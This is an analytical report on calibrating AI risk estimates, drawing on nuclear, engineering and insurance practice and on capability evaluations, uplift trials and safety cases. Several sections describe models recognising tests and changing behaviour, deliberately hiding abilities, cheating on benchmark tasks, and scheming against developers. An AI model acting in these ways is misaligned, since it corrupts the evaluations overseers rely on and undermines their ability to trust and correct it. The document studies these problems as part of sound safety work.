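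Regulators also changed how they calculated the effects of a pipe break. Under rules from 1974, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,204°C). Operators had to calculate the temperature using prescribed assumptions, including that the fuel gave off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard figure. The calculated temperature was probably too high, but nobody could say by how much.

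After years of experiments, the NRC offered an alternative in 1988. Operators could calculate the temperature realistically if they also estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability (NRC guidance accepts 95%) of staying below the limit. If the realistic calculation gives 900°C, with a 5% chance that the true figure is above 1,050°C, the operator must compare 1,050°C with the limit. Engineers call this method "best estimate plus uncertainty". It takes one high percentile after combining all the uncertainties, which avoids the mistake that turned 27 into 720.

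The NRC kept several margins outside the calculation. It left the temperature limit unchanged, and operators must still assume that a piece of safety equipment fails during the accident. Reactors still need several independent barriers and backup systems, however small the calculated risk. When an operator proposes a change to a plant, the NRC considers both the mean risk and whether enough of these protections would remain.

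Some operators used the more realistic calculations to justify running their reactors at higher power. That may have been a sensible use of excess margin, but it supports a worry among those who favour conservative estimates, that once everyone can see how large a margin is, somebody will want to use it up.

Other industries also combine probabilities with fixed requirements. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five industries, including aviation and finance, and found that all of them use both. They want the same for AI, where quantitative risk models are only beginning to appear and developers can't yet guarantee much about how a system will behave.

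### Safety factors in engineering

An engineer who expects a beam to carry 10 tonnes might design it to hold 20, which is a safety factor of two. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace such factors, since loads and strengths both vary and no single ratio describes the danger.

*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) argues that engineers need both. Probabilities help them set priorities and compare safety measures. But in most applications engineers know too little to calculate an objective probability of failure, and they need safety factors to guard against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

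Suppose the load on the beam has a standard deviation of 1 tonne and its strength has a standard deviation of 2, both with normal distributions. The calculated chance of failure is then about 4 in a million. Now suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the builder used the wrong steel and halved the strength. That beam would fail about half the time, which adds about 500 in a million to the risk. The original calculation was correct for the dangers it included but left out the largest one. A larger safety factor would give some protection against bad steel, and perhaps against errors nobody had thought of.

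A supporter of probabilistic methods would reply that the engineer should have included the chance of bad steel. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, thinks such methods should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but notes that in practice engineers also rely on robust designs and quality checks. Nobody can list every possible mistake, so some allowance for the unlisted ones makes sense.

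The engineer builds that allowance into the beam, however, and still reports an expected load of 10 tonnes. Doorn and Hansson's argument therefore supports stronger safeguards or a lower threshold for AI models whose dangers nobody can quantify, more than it supports reporting a higher risk. Engineers have also learned from many past failures roughly how large a safety factor should be, but AI developers have no comparable record for judging whether tripling their safeguards, or an estimate, would be enough.

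### The insurer's two lines

Since 2016 the EU's Solvency II rules have required insurers to value what they owe policyholders in two parts. The first is a best estimate, the probability-weighted average of future payments, adjusted for interest. The second is a risk margin, the extra that another insurer would want for taking over the policies. Insurers must usually calculate the two separately.

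Suppose an insurer has sold policies against cyberattacks, and the claims will take two years to settle. The claims have a 90% chance of costing €7 million and a 10% chance of costing €17 million, so the best estimate is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 17 = €8 million. Another insurer taking over the policies would need to hold capital in case the claims came to €17 million. If it had to hold €9 million in each of the two years, and the rules put the cost of capital at 6% a year, the risk margin would be 6% × (9 + 9) = €1.08 million, ignoring interest.

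| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | €8.00 million |
| Risk margin | €1.08 million |
| Total | €9.08 million |

The capital is a further protection, separate from both lines. Insurers must hold enough to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years.

Reporting the margin separately lets legislators change it without changing the best estimate. The EU has decided to lower the 6% rate to 4.75% from January 2027. That change alone would reduce the margin in the example to about €0.86 million and leave the best estimate at €8 million. If the insurer had reported only the €9.08 million total, an outsider could not tell whether a later fall meant fewer expected claims or less caution.

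The developer of the biology model could use the same format, with a best estimate of 1 in 1,000, a margin of 2 in 1,000, and a total of 3 in 1,000. But an insurer can check its best estimates against actual claims, and it calculates the margin as the rules require. The developer would have no record of attacks to check its best estimate against, and would have to justify the size of its margin in some other way.

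## Do capability evaluations understate or overstate the danger?

Tests usually understate what an AI model can do, because testers have less time and fewer tools than the people who will later use it. But even an accurate score can overstate the danger, because somebody still has to turn the model's help into an attack. A calibrated assessor has to correct for both errors.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

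A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong software.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) concludes that safety evaluations "can only provide a lower bound on potential risks", because testers can't always draw out everything a model can do. That reason supports a lower bound on capability, but not on risk, which also depends on whether anyone uses the capability to do harm. The paper recommends testing each model with and without its safeguards. A safeguarded model may score badly only because it refuses, and an attacker who gets round the refusals, or steals the model, will then have a more capable model than the score suggests.

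Testers also work under tight limits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's staff choose a scaffold (software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and adjust it on a few practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, with a cap on time and the amount of text. The process takes at least a week or two. After release, thousands of users can spend months finding better instructions and writing better scaffolds. techUK, a British trade body, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still considers scaffolding a key factor in advancing AI capabilities.

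Attackers can also try again after a failure, but this helps them less if the model fails the same tasks every time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, six tries raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%. If it had an independent 50% chance on each attempt at every task, six tries would raise the rate to 98%. An assessor who corrects for retries therefore needs the results for each task, because using only the average would make the correction far too large.

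### Tests that strong models have outgrown

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model is expected to complete half the time. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its test had too few tasks that long.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the effect on METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The top of the interval is 5.5 times the central estimate, which is only 2.3 times the bottom. Because the interval is so lopsided, the mean, and therefore the best estimate,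 is probably above 12 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test that METR published in November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article that draws on other outlets' coverage, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon of the best models has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that most of the human completion times in the new test are estimates.

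At that rate the time horizon of the best models more than triples in six months, so an assessment that covers future models goes out of date quickly. METR allowed for this when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025. It extrapolated the trend in capabilities over the next six months and tried to put an upper limit on the risk. Extrapolating the expected trend corrects a bias, and using an upper limit instead of the expected value adds caution.

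METR's human times contain errors in both directions. METR counts only successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task than a professional already familiar with the project would. Correcting for that would lower the time horizons, so an assessor who made only the first correction would be using only the evidence that points to greater danger.

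### Models that recognise a test

Test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, matters most in alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a chance not to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

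The 96% figure doesn't show how often the model behaved differently, because it may have considered the possibility and carried on as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's results for the finished model, which come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and found signs in 43% of its test transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, was 36%.

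However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. A model might behave better when it suspects a test, which would make the results too reassuring, and this is what most people worry about. A model that takes a scenario for fiction might also do something it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

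Capability tests have the same problem if a model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Neither limitation has a known average error that an assessor could add to a score. Developers could estimate that average and correct for it if they compared a model's results when it suspected a test with its results when it didn't. Until then, test recognition mainly widens the range of plausible results. An assessor who thinks models are more likely to hide ability than to exaggerate it should still raise the best estimate somewhat, but will have to judge by how much.

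### When a high score overstates what a model can do

A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if its successes are real. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes models that cheated on some of the long tasks they appeared to have completed. METR's reviewers look for cheating and rescore the attempts where they find it, but a developer that relies on automatic marking could count those attempts as successes.

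Even when a model passes a test without cheating, it may not do as well at ordinary work. Test designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. These are also the easiest tasks to train models on, so models improve fastest at them. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check.

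METR's November test included some of that harder work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

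Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between tests and real work. He used data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their employees give to AI models to estimate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times longer than the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than the one from Google's.

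These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a general index of test scores instead of using METR's direct measurements. Critics have also pointed out that if more than 20% of employees' requests were impossible for anyone, no model could reach 80% success.

How well test scores predict real danger depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a water company's software can check immediately whether a suspected flaw is exploitable, so the task resembles those in the tests. METR found that AI agents did well at this kind of work, but much worse when they needed stealth, strategic judgement or an understanding of an opponent. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can find flaws than that it can carry out a whole intrusion undetected.

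### What happened in the laboratory

In biology, researchers have run randomised trials to measure how much AI models help untrained people. The results depend heavily on whether participants work at a computer or in a laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities.

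Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave about half of them access to AI models and the rest only the internet.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Comparison |
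|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference (p = 0.759) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (p = 0.059) |
| Success on a typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Four of 77 people succeeded with AI, and five of 76 succeeded without it. With so few successes, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The trial might therefore have missed an effect even if AI help nearly tripled the success rate. The pooled estimate uses more of the data and suggests a modest benefit, but Hong and colleagues calculated it after seeing the results, and its interval is also consistent with no benefit.

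Suppose a developer estimates the risk its biology model adds by assuming that attackers' chances of success rise by the same ratio as the novices' scores. With the written test's ratio of 4.16, the model adds 3.16 times the risk that existed without it, and with the laboratory trial's ratio of 1.4, it adds 0.4 times that risk. The developer's estimate of added risk would be about eight times as high if it used the written test, even if both trials were perfectly accurate.

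The trials measured different things, so nobody should treat that factor of eight as a general correction. The laboratory trial also used novices who had only a few weeks and models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, so it provides little evidence about how much a current model would help a trained biologist. But it shows that a developer can't assume high scores on written questions will carry over to laboratory work.

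### Which way have forecasts been wrong?

Assessors also have to predict what the next models will do, and recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group to overestimate it, by a small margin.

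The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about both capability and harm. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts didn't expect models to do so until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later found that an OpenAI model had reached that level by April 2025.

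| Forecast | What happened | Subject of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026: a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year | About 12 hours by February, after which Cotra expected over 100 by the end of the year | Capability |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September | Capability |
| Biology experts: AI matches top virologists on the test after 2030 | Reached by April 2025 | Capability |
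| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Commercial use |
| Biology experts: a 1.5% annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic once AI matches top virologists | Too early to check | Harm |

The first three rows are evidence of a bias that forecasters can correct. Forecasters who have repeatedly predicted that capabilities would arrive later than they did should make their next forecast earlier. But these errors aren't independent, because one unexpectedly fast period of progress can make many forecasts wrong at once. Forecasters who have already adjusted for that period could predict the next capabilities too early.

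Nobody can score the last row in the same way, because a year without a major epidemic is very likely whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The experts were wrong about when AI would pass the virology test, but that doesn't show they were wrong about what would follow. They expected AI to pass in the 2030s, and since it already has, their own figures imply that the estimate should rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, leaving aside any new safeguards. Raising it above 1.5% because "forecasters always underestimate AI" would apply a correction for errors about capability to a forecast of harm.

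By contrast, the laboratory trial suggests that capability evaluations may overstate the danger, because passing a written test may be a poor sign that a model can help people in practice. This is a reason to question whether the estimated risk should rise fivefold when a model passes one.

### Correcting a score of 40%

Now suppose the developer of the cyber model tests it on 100 hacking tasks, and it completes 40 of them. For five earlier models, the developer has compared its own test scores with what skilled outside users achieved on the same tasks within a year of release. The elicitation gaps were 4, 8, 10, 14 and 24 percentage points, an average of 12. The corrected estimate is therefore

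40% + 12 points = 52%

Anything the developer adds beyond 52% is a margin, unless it corrects some other error for which there is evidence.

The average of 12 points may need adjusting. Criminals don't publish their results, so the developer may have missed the largest gaps. If the gaps have been shrinking because its testers have improved, 12 is too high for the newest model. A fixed number of points also can't suit every score, because a model that completes 95% of the tasks can gain only five more. Time horizons have a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A correction estimated from weak models may therefore be wrong for strong ones.

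A cautious developer might add the largest past gap, 24 points, instead of the average, and report 64%. Of those 24 points, 12 correct for bias and 12 are added for caution. If the new model is like the earlier ones, its gap is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so 64% would be too low about one time in six, when the new gap is the largest, and too high in most other cases.

### Should assessors treat every result as a lower bound?

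Some supporters of conservative assessment want developers to treat every test result as a lower bound and add a safety margin to it. They are right that a raw score is usually too low, so a developer that reports 40% as its estimate of what determined users could do is probably underestimating. But a lower bound doesn't show how far above it the true figure might be. If a model scores 40%, the true figure could be 41% or 100%, so on this reasoning alone no test could ever show that a model was too weak to be dangerous. Assessors therefore have to estimate the gap, and most of what they learn by doing so corrects the bias in the raw score.

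A developer with records like those above can work out exactly how much of the 24-point margin is caution, but one that has never compared its scores with later results can't tell whether adding 24 points is cautious or still too little. Such a developer could commission outside experts to spend several months testing a few of its older models, and use the gaps between its original scores and theirs as a guide.

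Developers who both correct the score and add a safety margin can also easily count the same gap twice, because the margin in the EU's code of practice partly covers that gap too. If assessors have already raised the score to 52% and managers add 12 points for the same gap, the developer will work with 64% without anyone having decided to be that cautious.

The developer can be cautious and still record 52% as its best estimate. Suppose its capability threshold is 55%. The new model reaches that if its elicitation gap is at least 15 points. Based on the five past gaps, the chance of this is between one in six and one in three. If a wrong "no" would again do 19 times as much harm as a wrong "yes", the developer should answer "yes" whenever the chance is above 5%, so it should add the safeguards.

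## How does a safety case turn doubt into a risk figure, and can the figure be checked?

The corrected score of 52% on the hacking tasks is only one piece of evidence. Before releasing the model, the developer must also ask whether the tasks covered the right skills, whether the safeguards will hold, and what happens if some of its own reasoning is wrong. A safety case sets out this reasoning claim by claim, and researchers have tried to combine the doubts about each claim into one figure. Several of their methods give an upper limit on the risk instead of a best estimate. For rare catastrophes, developers can check some of the inputs against experience, but almost never the final figure.

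### Adding up the doubts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering, to an "inability" argument (that a model is too weak to cause serious harm). Reviewers judge how likely each supporting claim is to be true, given its evidence, and then work out how confident they can be in the conclusion.

The simplest way to turn doubt into a risk figure is to add up the doubts. Suppose the developer argues from three claims that its cyber model can't help criminals shut down the water company.

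| Claim | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks cover every skill the attack needs | 95% | 5% |
| The testers drew out nearly everything a determined user could | 97% | 3% |
| The model did not hide its abilities | 98% | 2% |

The conclusion follows if all three claims are true. The chance that at least one is false is at most 5% + 3% + 2% = 10%, so the developer can be at least 90% confident in the conclusion. If the claims are independent, the developer can multiply its confidence in each, which gives 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 90.3%.

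Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independence, but the sum of the doubts is a valid upper limit without it. When claims tend to fail together, the true doubt is smaller than the sum. Here it could be as low as 5%, the largest single doubt, so the 10% is conservative by at most a factor of two. Reviewers may also doubt that the three claims are enough to establish the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues treat the claims' sufficiency as a further claim, and a 4% doubt about it would raise the total to 14%.

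Small doubts about the parts of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about the whole. In a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, Barrett and colleagues found that reviewers would need about 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the whole. When they used invented confidence figures, mostly between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gave 20% confidence in the conclusion, and adding up the doubts left no confidence. A full safety case has many more parts, and each extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the total, so a thorough case can score lower than a careless one. For this reason, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who set out Assurance 2.0, say the absolute figures mean little. They recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or to find its weakest part.

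A safety case also needs an estimate of confidence in each claim. Barrett and colleagues tried getting these estimates from a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 professional roles. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The researchers then asked the panel about eight objections to a published safety case on cyberattacks, and it gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right. Its answers were similar across ten repetitions.

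That consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because 50 copies of one model share the same blind spots. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. This may have helped its calibration on ordinary questions. But a safety case needs forecasters who can distinguish 99% from 99.9%, and 100 questions are too few to show whether anyone can.

To turn the 10% doubt in the example into an estimate of the risk of an attack, the assessors have to say what they expect to happen if the argument is wrong. The risk is not itself 10%, because even if one of the claims is false, the model might still be too weak to help criminals, or they might not use it.

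### Assuming the worst if the argument is wrong

Software engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference to turn doubt into a risk figure. The assessor considers every probability distribution that fits what an expert has been willing to state, and uses the one that gives the most cautious answer (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the basic case in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

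Suppose an expert is 95% confident that a system's probability of failure is at most 0.001 each time someone uses it, and will say nothing more. In the worst case that fits this statement, the system fails with a probability of exactly 0.001 if the expert is right, and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next use is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

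In general, if the expert's doubt is x and the claimed limit is y, the cautious bound is x + y − xy. The table shows that the claimed limit has little effect on this bound.

| Claimed limit on the probability of failure | Bound with 5% doubt | Bound with 1% doubt | Bound with 0.1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.10% | 1.10% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.00% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

The bound can never be lower than the doubt, so when the doubt is 5%, making the claim a hundred times stronger hardly changes the bound. Cutting the doubt to 1% reduces the bound by nearly four-fifths.

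The formula shows that even a more cautious figure can require great confidence in the original claim. In the early 1990s, experts assessing Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor could not agree that the evidence for its main protection software supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recall that some people seemed to think 1 in 1,000 was so conservative that they could treat it as true. By the formula, treating it as true requires 99.91% confidence in the original claim of 1 in 10,000. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review showed that the plant needed no more, and later tests of the software supported the figure.

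The bound falls quickly as a system is used without failing. For an expert who is 95% confident in a limit of 1 in 2,000, the bound starts at about 5%, then drops to 0.23% after ten uses without a failure and 0.07% after 100. But this calculation requires tests that resemble real use and a reliable way of noticing failures. Attackers look for the unusual request that gets past the safeguards, and the developer may never hear about the requests that succeed. A hundred harmless conversations with a model therefore provide little evidence about what the next attacker could do.

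A cautious bound for one question can also be badly wrong for another. Applying the 5.1% separately to each of 100 uses gives a 99.5% chance of at least one failure. The expert's statement implies a chance of at most 14%, which is the result if there is a 5% chance that the system always fails and a 95% chance that it fails once in 1,000 uses. Bishop and colleagues warn against reusing a bound in this way. Salako's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives worst cases directly for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

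Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, calculate risk using the worst failure rate an assessor finds credible if the safety argument is wrong. This replaces the assumption that the system would then fail every time, which few people believe. In their example, a manufacturer claims a failure rate of one in a billion, and the assessor is 99% confident in the claim but thinks the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. This gives an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses of this kind are "so often wrong".

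The 2024 paper suggests that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have proved wrong, and by how much. Such a record would also give them a best estimate. Suppose 5% of claims like the developer's turned out to be wrong, and the average chance of an attack in those cases was 2%. If the chance is 0.1% when the claim is right, the overall estimate is

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.195%

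The cautious bound of 5.1% is 26 times higher than the best estimate. At the water-company example's action threshold of 0.5%, the developer would install the safeguards if it used the bound, but not if it used the best estimate. No one has a long record of this kind for AI, so the 2% would have to come from expert judgement. It would still be more believable than assuming 100%, which is also a judgement.

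### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

An inability argument no longer works once a model is capable enough to be dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches an argument that such a model's safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen limit.

The developer first pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then puts these times into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the AI model adds to the harm that novices would do anyway:

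added harm per year = a × D × (P₁ − P₀)

Here a is the number of serious attempts a year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. P₁ is the average chance that an attempt succeeds with the safeguarded model, and P₀ is the average chance with no model. P₁ and P₀ both depend on how long novices are willing to keep trying.

Suppose five novices a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and a success kills 1,000 people on average. Each novice's chance of success is 0.1% without AI and 1% with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes 60 of the 100 days, only 40 are left for progress on the attempt, and the chance falls to, say, 0.3%. The safeguarded model then adds 5 × 1,000 × 0.2% = 10 expected deaths a year, compared with 45 for the unprotected one.

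Clymer and colleagues build caution into almost every input. They say the red team should be more skilled than the average novice, at least as well equipped, and well paid for its successes, and that experts should choose cautious values for the other inputs. They admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, such as that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. But they think developers can make all the assumptions conservative.

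These margins multiply, as they did in the EPA's cancer estimates, and it isn't always obvious which direction is cautious. Overstating the number of attempts raises the estimated added harm, but overstating P₀, the rate at which novices succeed without AI, lowers it because the formula subtracts P₀. If the experts in the example put P₀ at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the estimated added deaths fall from ten to five. Two experts told to "assume the worst" could therefore push the result in opposite directions.

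Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They accept that conservative choices are one way to deal with the uncertainty, but warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. They want researchers to develop evaluations that are reliable without being highly conservative.

Some caution also goes into the developer's actions, where it doesn't distort the risk estimate. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach the limit. In a simulation with example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit after someone discovered a method that defeated all the safeguards at once, so a month was fast enough. It would be too slow if attackers could do serious harm within days.

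*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a broader criticism from safety engineering, that AI safety cases mostly rest on a developer's failure to find problems in a finished model. Aircraft are safe because engineers reduce the dangers throughout the design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Without a similar process, the paper warns, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision. Giving each claim a probability would not solve this, because reviewers can only score the claims the case includes.

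### How much evidence would rule out scheming?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated how strong the evidence would need to be for future AI systems that outperform top human experts at almost all intellectual work. One danger is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that the available evidence will look quite favourable, and even then would put the chance of scheming at about 3%. Greenblatt suggests that a "high-assurance" safety case should limit the risk of existential catastrophe to 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

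Lowering the estimated chance that a model is scheming from 3% to 0.25% requires evidence that is about 12.3 times more likely if the model is not scheming than if it is. This likelihood ratio is the odds at 3% (3 to 97, or 0.0309) divided by the odds at 0.25% (0.25 to 99.75, or 0.00251), and it is slightly below Greenblatt's figure of 13. If honest models always passed a certain test, a pass would provide this much evidence only if no more than about 8% of scheming models passed too.

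The developer could argue instead that its controls would stop a scheming model from doing harm. If every uncontrolled scheming model would cause a catastrophe, the controls must cut the risk from 3% to 0.25%, a factor of 12. If only half of them would, the risk starts at 1.5%, and a factor of six is enough. The factor of 12 therefore rests on a worst-case assumption, like assuming that software always fails if the expert is wrong.

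Greenblatt doubts that companies could meet the 0.25% limit if they built such systems within a few years, or that they would pause development until they could. A model might well be safe even though nobody could prove it. The safety case would then fail, but an assessor could still report a 3% risk and say which evidence would change that estimate. Greenblatt prefers this kind of analysis if the company is likely to go ahead anyway, and is less interested in tests that would support a safety case if they went well but change nothing if they went badly.

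### Modelling the whole path to harm

SaferAI, a French non-profit, uses a method that starts from the ways an attack could happen instead of from an argument that the model is safe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six steps. Assessors choose representative scenarios, break each into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators such as test scores, ask experts how each part changes with those indicators, and combine the answers. For cyberattacks, the parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes.

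For each part, the experts give a most likely value and a range. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation: it draws a random value for each part, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. A developer could report the mean as the best estimate, along with the 95th percentile, without multiplying cautious values together.

Murray and colleagues believe that this lets them reach conclusions with high confidence, which safety cases have struggled to do. But the simulation only includes uncertainty that the experts reported. If they left out a type of attack, running it a million times won't show that it's missing. Doubt about whether the model is right can therefore outweigh the other uncertainty here too, and someone has to estimate that doubt separately.

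Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm caused by AI to check their models against. Cyberattacks offer the best chance to check them because they are common. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold but actual losses stay flat, the assessors know they have to explain the discrepancy. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks only puts an upper limit on the risk.

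*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) lists unsolved problems in the field, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts. They include how to structure a model, how many scenarios are enough, how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to validate the result, and how modellers should keep track of their assumptions.

### What a record without disasters can show

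Suppose 300 trials pass without a catastrophe. If the true rate were 1% per trial, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the record is reasonable evidence that the rate is below about 1%. It is little help in judging how far below, because the chance of seeing no catastrophes would be 74% at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and almost 100% at 1 in a million.

As a rule of thumb, if no event occurs in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/n. To show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, assessors therefore need about 3,000 trials without an event. If each trial is one model in use for a year, ten developers with one model each would need 300 years. The models, attackers and safeguards would all have changed long before then, so the later trials would provide little evidence about the earlier models.

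A good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't show that someone can estimate very small probabilities accurately. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event, and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably which is better using the Brier score. It would take about 100 million using the logarithmic score, which penalises small probabilities more heavily when the event happens. If both forecast the same events, luck affects their scores in similar ways, so about 100,000 forecasts would be enough with the logarithmic score, but that is still far more than any AI assessor will make.

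A forecaster who understates a risk can be exposed much faster than one who overstates it. If the event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance looks far more credible than someone who said one in a million. If the event is a catastrophe, though, that evidence comes too late to be useful.

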